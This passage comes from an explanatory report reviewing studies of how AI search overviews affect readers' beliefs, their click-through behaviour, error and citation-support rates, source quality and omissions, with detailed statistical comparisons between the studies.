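People with weak initial beliefs moved further than people with strong ones. Participants also moved further on factual claims (15.4 points on average) than on opinions (10.9), though the AI's answers did change opinions. The researchers arranged for the AI to agree with participants half the time. Agreement then rose to 65.2%, when it should have stayed near 50% if the answers had made no difference.

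Participants moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of trials, partly because they misread it. When asked which side the AI had taken, they answered incorrectly in about one trial in ten. Measured against the position they thought the AI had taken, participants moved away in only 12.2% of trials. A hurried reader can likewise misread a correct search summary and come away with a false belief.

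These participants knew they were reading AI answers and were told to reconsider their views. The comparison between tones is sound because each person saw all of them, but their views probably shifted more than those of someone glancing at an overview would.

### Accurate answers and wrong ones

The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that AI answers can correct false beliefs. The AI was always right about the factual claims, but participants didn't know this. They judged 63.3% of the claims correctly before reading its answers and 80.0% afterwards, so about one judgement in five was still wrong after they had seen the right answer.

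That improvement is relative to having no information, but a searcher without a summary still has the links. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) made a more relevant comparison, between a search tool based on a language model and a traditional search engine. People using the AI tool finished faster and were more satisfied. Their decisions were about as accurate as those of people using ordinary search when the tool's information was correct, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped people spot errors and make better decisions.

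These two studies suggest that correct summaries mostly save people time, since many would have found the answer anyway, but that wrong ones can leave people worse off than the links would have. Whether summaries help overall therefore depends heavily on how often they are wrong. Errors may also be especially persuasive when they come with reasons. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations changed beliefs more than accurate ones did.

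A wrong AI answer can also lead people to give an answer when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study that gave people access to a model that was usually wrong on the questions they were asked. They answered 9% correctly, compared with 27% for people without AI. Only 3% of those with the model were willing to say they didn't know, compared with 44% of those without it. Paying for correct answers raised accuracy only to 16%. The researchers deliberately chose a model that would usually be wrong, and participants chose whether to ask it, so these figures don't describe search summaries.

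### Small and null effects

Other experiments suggest a smaller effect. In *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 483 Americans read a page of search results and listened to an AI-generated podcast on the same topic, in either order. Topics included abortion and whether obesity is a disease. Afterwards, 41% had the same attitude as before, 25% held their original view more strongly, 17% held it less strongly, and 17% had changed sides. The study had no comparison group that saw and heard nothing, so some of these changes may be normal variation in how people answer the same question twice.

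Wang and colleagues report that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes slightly more (d = 0.10). This is doubtful because the figure comes from the part of their statistical model that describes attitudes before participants had read or heard anything. The parts that measure change show no significant difference between the two orders.

Their results for people who saw the results page first are more useful here. Pages that ranked the links to favour one side moved attitudes no more than a balanced page did, and the estimates pointed, if anything, away from the favoured side. Every page had an AI overview written from the same even mix of ten sources, which may have cancelled out the slanted ranking. The experiment didn't test pages without an overview, so it can't show whether this happened. With about 80 people in each group, it could also easily have missed an effect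 of the size that Xu, Dash and colleagues found.

Longer exposure does not necessarily produce a larger effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports this result from a field experiment. Political views are harder to change than beliefs about an unfamiliar question, such as the one about a sweetener, because people have usually held them for years, and the experiments above found smaller shifts where people started with firm beliefs or prior knowledge. Still, the result is a reason not to estimate a year's effect by multiplying a shift measured after four minutes by the number of overviews someone sees.

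Immediate and lasting effects also differ in learning. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding a chat interface to search helped people learn at the time, but did not help them remember more later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) likewise distinguishes correcting a particular false belief from making someone better at recognising the next one.

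Studies have found that conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but these findings are a poor guide to the effects of search summaries. In a conversation, the AI can respond to the person's own reasons, and the person has agreed to take part. The change in belief is also hard to measure. *Just the Facts* (2026) points out that participants in the original studies rated an AI-written restatement of their belief, which often included the evidence they had given for it. Participants who gave a lower rating might have rejected only that evidence and still believed in the conspiracy.

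### People who do not otherwise use AI

None of these experiments reports separate results for people who see AI text only when they haven't asked for it. Many adults never use chatbots, but the samples include few of them. In the experiment on detail and tone, 97.5% of participants had used language models and 94.1% had at least moderate trust in AI. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* recruited only people with some experience of chatbots. Xu, Dash and colleagues break down their results by trust in AI rather than use of it.

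Non-users probably trust AI less. If so, the results on trust suggest that reassuring summaries change their attitudes less than other people's, while alarming ones change them about as much. But distrust of AI can protect readers only if they realise that an AI wrote the text. In the experiment on one-sided summaries, 387 participants, about one in five, were wrong about whether their page had contained an AI summary. The researchers suggest that some had read the summary without recognising it as one.

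A rough check of the published figures suggests that the summaries did influence the 387 people, though perhaps less than the rest. The summaries accounted for 5.2% of the variation in attitudes across the whole sample, and 5.9% without those people. If the summaries had not influenced them at all, and they were spread evenly across the groups, the figure for the whole sample should have been nearer 4%. They are the closest the experiments come to readers who never chose to consult an AI and don't know that they have read one. The result suggests that such readers can be influenced, but it can't show whether someone with no experience of AI would be influenced more or less than a regular user.

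## Do readers check the summary or stop there?

A one-sided or wrong summary does less harm if its readers open other pages. Someone who reads that daily ibuprofen is harmless can open a page about kidney damage and reconsider. Most searchers don't open any pages, and AI overviews make them even less likely to do so.

### An experiment that hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen used their browser extension to test whether overviews replace visits to other websites. For two weeks, it hid every overview from 374 randomly chosen people and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 people saw Google as usual, and the remaining 295 got AI Mode. Afterwards, more than 95% of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

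The extension recorded when Google had generated an overview, even if the extension then hid it, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search with and without one. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the June 2026 revision of the paper reports that people averaged 0.37 clicks on outside websites per search when they could see the overview and 0.62 when they couldn't. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) puts the reduction at 39.8%, up from 38% in the April draft. The count includes links inside the overview but not advertisements.

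Zero-click searches, which end without a visit to any outside page, rose from 54% to 73% of searches when Google showed an overview, a relative increase of 34.5% before rounding. Of every 100 searches that triggered an overview, 27 led to an outside page, compared with 46 if Google had shown only links. The overview therefore prevented checking in about two in five of the searches that would have involved any. But 54 of the 100 would have ended on the results page anyway, so people often didn't check even without AI.

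In searches with at least one click, people in both groups opened about 1.4 pages on average (clicks per search divided by the share of searches with any click, or 0.37 / 0.27 and 0.62 / 0.46). The overview seems to affect whether people open any pages, but not how many they open once they start. Comparing several sources was uncommon with or without AI.

Two checks support the result. On searches where Google generated no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups, and about 60% of participants kept the extension installed. Sen told Seufert in an interview, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that clicks again rose for participants whose overviews were hidden.

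The effect was clearest for searches seeking information, which made up 71% of the total. Searches for a particular website or for something to buy showed no clear effect, but those samples were smaller. Almost all of the reduction in clicks came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 87% of overviews appear. Hiding a lower overview made no measurable difference, although Google chose the positions, so searches with lower overviews may have differed in other ways. Since summaries in the middle of the page still shifted opinions in the attitude experiment, moving an overview down might restore clicks without removing its influence.

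In the April draft, overviews reduced clicks by about 0.32 per search among people over 37, compared with 0.18 among younger people. The reduction was also larger among people comfortable using AI tools.

Agarwal and Sen measured clicks and reported satisfaction, not beliefs.

A second randomized experiment, by Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues, supports the finding on clicks. It included 1,100 people using Google in their everyday browsing. Removing both overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches leading to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, according to Lazuk (2026) in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. The closest figure in Agarwal and Sen's April draft is 10 points, averaged over searches with and without overviews.

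### Clicks in a more representative sample

Agarwal and Sen's participants were active desktop users who did paid studies. Pew Research Center's browsing panel represents American adults better, but nobody randomized what its members saw. Chapekis and colleagues looked at what panel members did immediately after each visit to a Google results page in March 2025. Members clicked on a search result after 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview after about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

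The simple comparison between 8% and 15% could mislead, because Google chooses which searches get an overview. Perhaps those searches would have drawn fewer clicks anyway. Chapekis and colleagues therefore fitted a regression, a statistical model that compares otherwise similar cases. It controlled for the number of words in the search, whether it was a question, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and each person's own tendency to click. For short searches that weren't questions, an overview went with a reduction of about half in the odds of a click:

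e^(−0.68) ≈ 0.51

The estimated gap was smaller for longer searches, but the association with fewer clicks remained.

The regression does not control for what the searcher wanted. "How tall is the Eiffel Tower" and "how do I appeal a parking fine" are both questions, are almost the same length and contain a noun and a verb, but only the second is likely to need another page. In the experiment, when the extension hid the overviews, searches that had triggered one drew 0.61 clicks each, compared with 0.66 for searches that had not, according to the April draft. The two kinds of search were therefore not very different to begin with, at least in that sample, so most of the gap in the panel probably came from the overviews themselves.

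PPC Land reports that Google dismissed the panel results as based on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The data do have weaknesses. Besides rerunning the searches a month late, the researchers recorded only the next page visited and compared it with only the first three sources in each overview, so someone who opened the fifth source would not count among the 1%.

That 1% is a share of visits, not of clicks. If one visit in 100 led to a cited source and eight led to an ordinary result, cited sources received about one click in nine. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. Both figures suggest that readers who check are far more likely to use the ordinary results than the sources the overview cites.

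### Reading the results without opening them

Searchers can partly check an overview by reading the short extracts that come with the ordinary results, and click data doesn't record this. Someone who reads "ibuprofen is safe every day" in the overview and "long-term use can damage the kidneys" three results below has seen a reason to doubt the overview without clicking anything.

Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, recorded where 36 people looked while completing ten search tasks. Each page copied Google's layout, with an AI overview above the links. Participants still scanned the links much as earlier studies had described, but they engaged significantly more with the AI text. The top left of the page drew the most attention, as it did before overviews existed.

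So people don't simply stop looking after reading the overview. But these participants were probably more careful than most people. Half had a master's degree, and everyone worked in a university laboratory with no time limit. The researchers also excluded health and politics, and the study can't show how people use citations because the overviews' source links were removed.

### Trusting the text less and following it anyway

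Whether people check a summary might depend on how much they trust it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) measured trust in a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. They used nine search questions, including whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. They took answers from Google's overviews and showed the same information to some people as AI-written and to others as ordinary search results. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the answer was.

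On average, people trusted the information less when they believed that AI had produced it. This is the least secure of the main results, because it was the only one whose statistical significance changed when Li and Aral repeated their tests with a method that randomly reshuffles who received which version. The AI label clearly reduced trust on only one of the nine questions, the one about inflation.

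Adding source links to the AI answers raised trust about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were genuine. Readers seem to take a link as a sign of reliability even if they don't follow it. Very few people open the cited sources on a real page, so most would not find out that a link failed to support the text.

People who rarely or never used generative AI trusted the AI answers less than regular users did. Links made both groups trust the answers more. Li and Aral write in their conclusion that links reassure less experienced people more easily, but they found no significant difference by how often people used AI. Links did have a larger effect on people without a college degree. Google's explanation of how its overviews work also raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, although the answers were the same.

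Lower trust is compatible with the experiments in which summaries changed attitudes, because Li and Aral measured trust in an AI answer relative to the same answer without the AI label. Suppose an ordinary paragraph would move someone 10 points on a 100-point scale, and learning that AI wrote it reduces that effect by a fifth. They would still move 8 points. A reader who recognises every fact in a summary as true may also be swayed by the facts it leaves out, without particularly trusting the writer.

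Distrust doesn't reliably make people check either. In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, people who had rated their trust in AI information below 4 out of 5 made 0.19 fewer outside clicks per search when they could see an overview. More trusting people made 0.27 fewer, but chance could explain the difference between the groups. Wang, Gleason and colleagues found that people restricted to AI Mode trusted the information they found on Google less, yet the share of their searches leading to an outside site fell by 18.8 points. Lazuk reports that these people's use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points, so some of them may have checked there.

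### What people learn when they don't open pages

Someone who reads only the summary may learn less, even if it is accurate. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants (abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). They theorize that people learn partly by finding pages and fitting them together, and that a ready-made summary removes that work.

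In Melumad and Yun's first experiment, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. The two groups might have found different facts, so in the second experiment they gave 1,979 people the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary. The third compared ordinary Google results about leading a healthier life with an AI Overview on that topic, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*.

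People who learned from summaries spent less time, said they had learned fewer new things, and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was shorter and more alike. Adding live web links to the summaries did not remove the difference. Melumad and Yun then asked 1,501 other people to rate the advice without telling them how the writers had learned. These readers found the advice based on summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

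Advice is an indirect measure of knowledge. Someone who spent three minutes on a task may write less because they put in less effort, even if they could have done just as well on a test. Payment didn't depend on the quality of the advice, so participants had little reason to try harder.

Studies that used tests instead of advice found that summaries can help. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of research on visual attention, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which AI-generated summaries or diagrams improved people's scores on a test taken right after a video. Morita and colleagues found a similar benefit from adding summaries to written stories.

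These results are compatible with Melumad and Yun's, because people in the video and story experiments had both the summary and the original. Melumad and Yun compared learning from a summary with learning from the pages. A summary may help people organise what they read and still be a poor replacement for reading it. The clicking experiments suggest that overviews often replace the pages in everyday search.

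### Perhaps the answer was enough

People may also leave without clicking because the results page has already answered their question. Someone who wants to know when a pharmacy closes has no reason to open another page once they've seen the closing time. Search researchers call this "good abandonment", and many searches ended this way before AI. A missing click does not by itself mean that someone failed to check something that needed checking.

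Some of the evidence is consistent with readers stopping because they found what they wanted. People who could see overviews did not run noticeably more searches than those who couldn't, although they might have if the overviews hadn't answered their questions. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5. The panel members' tendency to end their sessions after an overview also fits this explanation, but they could equally have given up.

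But people who lost overviews were no less satisfied, which suggests that overviews hadn't made searching much easier. Agarwal told Seufert that the survey might have missed small gains in convenience, because it came at the end of two weeks and people could have forgotten them. The survey did detect a difference in the AI Mode group, where people rated their satisfaction more than a point lower, even though many of those who disliked AI Mode had probably left the study by then.

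Google has described the clicks that follow an overview as higher quality. If overviews removed only brief, pointless visits, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference in time on the page, use of the back button or visits lasting under ten seconds. People therefore seem to be skipping some visits that would have held their attention. Sen says Google may be measuring something else, such as purchases, which the extension didn't record.

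None of this tests whether the answers people settled for were right. A person can be satisfied with a wrong answer and not look further because of that satisfaction. To test this, researchers have to know the correct answer and control the content of the overview.

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave each of 261 people one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help with female infertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction (a pulling treatment for the spine) helps with low back pain. Reviews of the medical evidence support only melatonin. Participants could type any search they liked and open real web pages. One group saw only links. A second group also saw an AI overview, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer whenever someone asked the medical question directly.

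Of the people who saw only links, 85.2% opened at least one result, compared with 64.2% of those who also saw the wrong overview. The links-only group answered correctly more often, at 65.9% versus 43.2%, but the two groups were almost equally confident, averaging 5.33 and 5.27 on a seven-point scale.

The favourable explanation therefore works well when the overview is right, but people can stop for the same reason, and feel just as sure, when it is wrong. Bink and colleagues made the overview wrong on purpose, so their results show how much damage an error can do but not how often errors occur.

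The researchers also found that 62.0% of people who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40.0% of those who opened none. Checking may have helped, but the people shown only links opened results most often and also had no wrong overview to mislead them. More careful people may also be more likely both to click and to answer correctly. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their main results, and it can't separate these explanations.

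Opening a page doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In the same trial, extracts with only a "yes" answer were about twice as common as those with only a "no", and they received 96.9% of the first clicks that went to either kind. Across all groups, 89.4% of people correctly answered "yes" for melatonin, but only 41.7% correctly answered "no" for antioxidants and 32.6% for traction. A person who doubts an overview and clicks on the most encouraging result may be no better informed.

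### Designs that encourage checking

Bink and colleagues gave a third group the same misleading overview and a chatbot meant to teach people to check it. The chatbot asked people how they would judge a source and encouraged them to look up what other sites reported about that source, a technique professional fact-checkers use. It didn't answer the medical question. The researchers expected this group to open more results and answer more accurately.

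Of the 92 people in the group, 89 wrote to the chatbot at least once, and the average conversation lasted about three minutes. Some participants appreciated its questions, and one wrote that the chatbot "made me think rather than just searching without thinking". Others found them tedious and wanted an answer.

But only 42.4% of the group opened any result, fewer than with the overview alone. The most likely reason is that people spent their time and patience on the conversation. Most used the chatbot before searching, and they had signed up for a seven-minute study. The average number of pages opened did not differ significantly between the groups.

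In this group, 52.2% answered correctly, almost 14 points below the links-only group and 9 points above the score with the overview alone. Bink and colleagues are too generous in describing this as matching the links-only group because the difference was not significant under the strict threshold they had set. The trial was too small to show whether the chatbot undid some of the harm or none of it.

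Simpler changes to the page have mixed results. In Li and Aral's experiment, colouring parts of an answer to show the model's confidence made people trust the answer less, even when some of the colouring signalled high confidence. It also made them click less and spend less time on the answer. Spatharioti and colleagues had earlier found that highlighting helped people spot errors, but a design that lowers trust won't necessarily make people check.

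In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw source links clicked more, spent longer on the answer and trusted it more. More prominent links might therefore encourage some readers to check the answer and others to trust it without checking. Google recently changed its own links, after the experiment, and Agarwal said the effect was not yet known.

Agarwal also suggested making the overview less prominent, by showing only a line or two or by asking people whether they want to see it. No experiment described here has tested either change. Agarwal doubts that Google would adopt them without regulation, because the company benefits from keeping people on its own pages.

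## How often are search summaries wrong or slanted?

In a February 2026 test of difficult factual questions, Google's AI Overviews were wrong 9% of the time. Other researchers' figures range from 0% to more than half, largely because they count different faults.

The overview about daily ibuprofen might give a false answer, such as that the drug is harmless for anyone. It might make an unsupported claim, meaning one that the cited pages contradict or don't contain, even if the claim is true. It might accurately repeat a poor source, such as the blog of a company that sells painkillers. Or its sentences might all be true and well sourced, but leave out kidney damage or mention it as something that "critics" worry about. An overview can have any of these faults without the others, so a false sentence can still match its source exactly.

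### False answers

The 9% comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested overviews for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test language models. It did so in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, so the error rate fell by two fifths, from 15% to 9%.

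Some of the remaining errors came from misreading a page that had the correct information. Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but still wrote that there was no record of his induction. Other errors came from sources that disagreed. An overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information.

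Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA itself contains wrong answers. If its answer key is wrong for 2 questions in 100, up to 2 of the 9 percentage points could be correct overviews that Oumi marked as errors. Adriance also said that the questions don't resemble real searches. This objection is harder to answer, because OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed in a preliminary round, so the failure rate was bound to be higher than on ordinary questions. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI model, HallOumi, which makes mistakes too.

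In another way, SimpleQA questions are easier than many real ones, because each has a single short, published answer. By contrast, whether daily ibuprofen is safe depends on the dose and the person's age, stomach and kidneys. The 9% error rate could therefore be too high for someone looking up a date and too low for someone who wants advice.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested advice more directly in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sending Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of realistic health conversations for which physicians wrote marking schemes. An answer might earn seven points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The language model GPT-4.1 marked the answers. In a check on 3,000 examples, it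 agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

A general check for factual errors appears to miss errors that an expert would look for. GPT-4.1 passed 93.4% of the 861 overviews it checked for factual errors in general. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had also listed specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews (about 458, or 13% of all those marked) made at least one. One such claim was that a patient should have blood tests every two weeks while taking a drug that can become toxic within days.

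These questions were harder than most searches. Half were longer than 31 words, and physicians had anticipated many of the mistakes because they are easy to make. The main results held when Agnoli and colleagues analyzed only single questions of 44 words or fewer. Overviews did much better on emergencies, recommending care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of the 413 cases that called for it.

The lowest error rate, 0%, comes from a test of Google's AI answers to voting questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes tests of Google's AI answers and ChatGPT on matters such as registration deadlines and primary dates. In autumn 2025, 6.9% of Google's 216 responses contained an error that the researchers could verify against official sources. In January and February 2026, none of Google's responses did.

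But part of this improvement came from a change around 2 February, when Google began replacing many of its written answers to election questions with lists of links, which can't misstate a deadline. All 79 responses that the researchers collected through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing were only links. ChatGPT also went from 8.2% to 0% while still writing full answers, so some of the improvement is probably real. However, the second round covered only three states, compared with six in the first.

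### Millions of errors an hour

The Decoder says that a 9% error rate means "millions of wrong answers every hour" at Google's scale. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives the assumptions behind such an estimate: 5 trillion Google searches a year, an overview on half of them, and an error in 9% of the overviews.

5 trillion × 0.50 × 0.09 = 225 billion a year

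225 billion / 8,760 hours ≈ 26 million an hour

The result depends heavily on the activation rate. With the 18% rate that Pew Research Center found in its browsing panel, the same calculation gives about 9 million an hour.

Both figures apply an error rate from deliberately hard questions to every overview, including those about football scores and closing times. If the true rate across ordinary searches were 1%, the two estimates would fall to about 2.9 million and 1 million an hour. "Millions" is therefore plausible even on fairly generous assumptions, but nobody has measured the error rate on a random sample of the overviews people see, so there is little reason to prefer 26 million to 3 million.

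An hourly total for the whole world is also a poor guide to how many wrong overviews any one reader sees. Members of the browsing panel would have seen an average of about 14 overviews a month. At a 9% error rate, each member would see between one and two wrong overviews a month, and at 1%, fewer than two a year. The hourly total also counts errors about museums and errors about medicines equally.

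### Claims that the sources don't support

Although overviews became more accurate between Oumi's two rounds, their links became less useful for checking them. In October, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers. In February, the figure was 56%. Combining these with the accuracy figures gives the share of all answers that were both correct and supported:

October: 0.85 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 54%

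February: 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 40%

So after the upgrade, a reader who checked the links could have confirmed a correct answer less often than before.

Every answer counted in these percentages was correct, and the fault was in the links. People sometimes mistake the figures for error rates. States United, for instance, refers to "error rates ranging from 37% to 56%".

Xu and colleagues found far fewer unsupported claims in the overviews they collected from trending searches. They had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into single facts. For example, a short overview about the 2026 American football draft became 13 claims, including the draft's dates and city and each channel showing it. The model then compared each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited and gave it one of five labels.

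Of 98,020 claims, 84.6% had direct support in the cited pages, 4.4% had looser support, and 11.0% were unsupported. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of claims, such as one that the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, when a source said the craft would only loop around it. For another 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another, bringing the share that were contradicted or in conflict to 4.1%. The remaining 7.0% did not appear in the cited pages. For example, one overview said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on the website AXS, which none of its sources mentioned.

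This isn't an error rate either, because the researchers didn't check whether the claims were true. AXS may well have been selling the tickets. A false claim also counts as supported if it repeats a mistake on the page.

The 11.0% figure probably also overstates how often claims lacked support. The researchers didn't read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, and 5,658 of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Correct weather claims could also be counted as unsupported if the forecast page changed before the researchers saved it. The 5.3% doesn't allow for this, so the true rate could be even lower.

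In the September health test, by contrast, HallOumi, the checking model Oumi also used, found support for only 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. Agnoli and colleagues also checked 100 statements by hand, found HallOumi too strict, and corrected the figure to 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no link.

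| Test | Questions | What the researchers counted | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | Hard factual questions | Correct answers | 56% |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Trending searches | Single claims | 11.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions | Cited statements | 43.3% |

Much of the gap between the first two rows arises because one counts individual claims and the other counts whole overviews. An overview with many claims has more chances to include an unsupported one. Xu and colleagues found that only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, so 58.1% contained at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's 56%. The figures are this close partly by luck, because the questions and the checking models differed.

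The researchers also used different standards for support. In the trending-search study, a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it. In the health study, the support had to come from a page linked to that particular statement. An overview that cited the right pages but attached them to the wrong statements would do well on the first test and poorly on the second. The searches differed too, since many trending searches are about sports fixtures and film awards, which news articles report plainly, while a long medical question may have no page that answers it directly.

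Better-supported overviews didn't give better answers in the health test (the correlation was 0.01), and overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as those with sources. This may be because Gemini writes largely from what it learned in training and Google's software then finds links that seem to fit. Agnoli and colleagues couldn't test this, because they had no version of Gemini without search to compare. Google's figures suggest that retrieval does help. Chandler reports that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information in 28% of queries in Google's tests and does better when combined with search. If those queries were as hard as Oumi's, retrieval would have prevented about two-thirds of the errors.

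The most worrying claims are those that the cited page contradicts, because the reader sees a reliable source credited with a statement it doesn't contain. Aral and colleagues describe an overview stating that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study it referred to had found the higher risk among women who did not have an abortion.

Apple's news alerts had the same fault, more visibly. In late 2024, an AI feature on iPhones began condensing several notifications from an app into one line. In December, its summary of BBC News alerts said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. This was false and the BBC had not reported it, but the line appeared beside the BBC's logo. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. These readers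 had signed up for alerts from a newsroom, so they had even less reason than a Google user to suspect they were reading a machine's paraphrase. The case shows how such an error can happen, but nobody published how many alerts Apple's software got wrong.

### The quality of the sources

Researchers disagree about whether overviews cite better or worse websites than ordinary results do. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers cited fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones. Xu and colleagues found the opposite on average.

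One difference is how they measured credibility. The first team used Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that sorts outlets into broad classes. The second used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. On this scale, the pages cited in overviews averaged 0.732 and the other links on the first page averaged 0.611. When Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, the pages cited in overviews still rated higher, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. A third measure, which infers reliability from how news sites link to one another, showed no clear difference.

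The advantage more likely comes from which ordinary links the researchers counted. Xu and colleagues included every link on the first page, about 32 per search, though most people never get that far down the page. Half of these links led to social platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, compared with only 14.2% of the overviews' citations. When the researchers compared overviews with only the top few links, the advantage disappeared.

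| Ordinary links counted | Average score of those links | Average score of overview sources |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole first page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

The overview scores vary a little because some searches had no links the researchers could score. The overview's sources are slightly worse than the top search result but clearly better than the results at the bottom.

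The queries also differed, since the fixed sample included shopping searches and the trending ones were mostly about sport. An outlet such as Reuters is likely to cover a big match but not to publish product reviews. The scores mainly cover news sites, and the researchers could match only 60% of overview citations and 49% of ordinary links to a score.

The health test supports the idea that the top of the page matters. Agnoli and colleagues rated the overviews' sources and the first five ordinary results on six criteria, such as whether a page named a qualified author and disclosed funding. The ordinary results did slightly better on four criteria and equally well on the other two. The overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results included more hospitals and public bodies, such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

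Averages like these are a weak guide to whether a given answer is right. Facebook was the second most cited source in Oumi's test, but it appeared in 5% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones, a small difference. Readers may also learn little about a page from the name of its website. Search Engine Journal reports that YouTube was the most cited source in one search-marketing firm's study of health overviews, at 4.43% of citations, but some of those videos may come from hospitals and others from people selling cures.

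### What a summary leaves out

An overview can mislead even when every statement in it is true, if it leaves out something important. In the health test, omissions were far more common than false statements. Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which covered key steps, caveats and warning signs. Even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing information and 11% for wrong information. HealthBench's marking schemes were designed for longer chatbot answers, so short overviews were bound to lose points. But omissions can still harm readers, such as someone who takes ibuprofen every day because the overview didn't mention stomach bleeding.

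*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined the results of 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. When a page showed both an AI overview and a featured snippet, the two were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time. In those cases at least one of them must have been wrong or incomplete, but the percentage doesn't show which. Agnoli and colleagues cite the same audit as finding that the vast majority of overviews left out basic medical safeguards.

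Answers to the voting questions could also leave people badly informed without containing a factual error. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, 44.4% of Google's written summaries left out at least one declared candidate. Before the switch to links, 55.6% of the summaries mentioned the state's official election website, where a voter could have found the full list.

Children may be less able to notice what a summary leaves out. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*, reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media collected more than 2,100 AI responses from Google Search using child accounts. The group rated the AI features an "unacceptable risk" for children, citing inaccurate information and poor handling of searches about mental health crises, among other problems. Google disputes the report. The rating reflects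 the worst responses as well as the typical ones, so it can't be converted into an error rate.

### How the wording of a search changes the answer

Two people searching for the same topic can get different overviews because they word their searches differently. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam studied this in Australia with two conspiracy theories. The older one claims that the trails behind aircraft, or "chemtrails", are part of a secret programme to control the weather. The newer one concerns 15-minute cities, an urban planning idea in which homes are close to shops, schools and other services. Conspiracy theorists say it is a global elite's plan to monitor and confine people.

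For a week in January 2026, the researchers ran neutral searches on both topics alongside searches that used believers' wording. For example, "15-minute cities" is neutral, while "15 minute city segregation" suggests that the searcher already suspects something. The loaded searches returned notably different overviews from the neutral ones, especially when the search mentioned less familiar parts of a theory.

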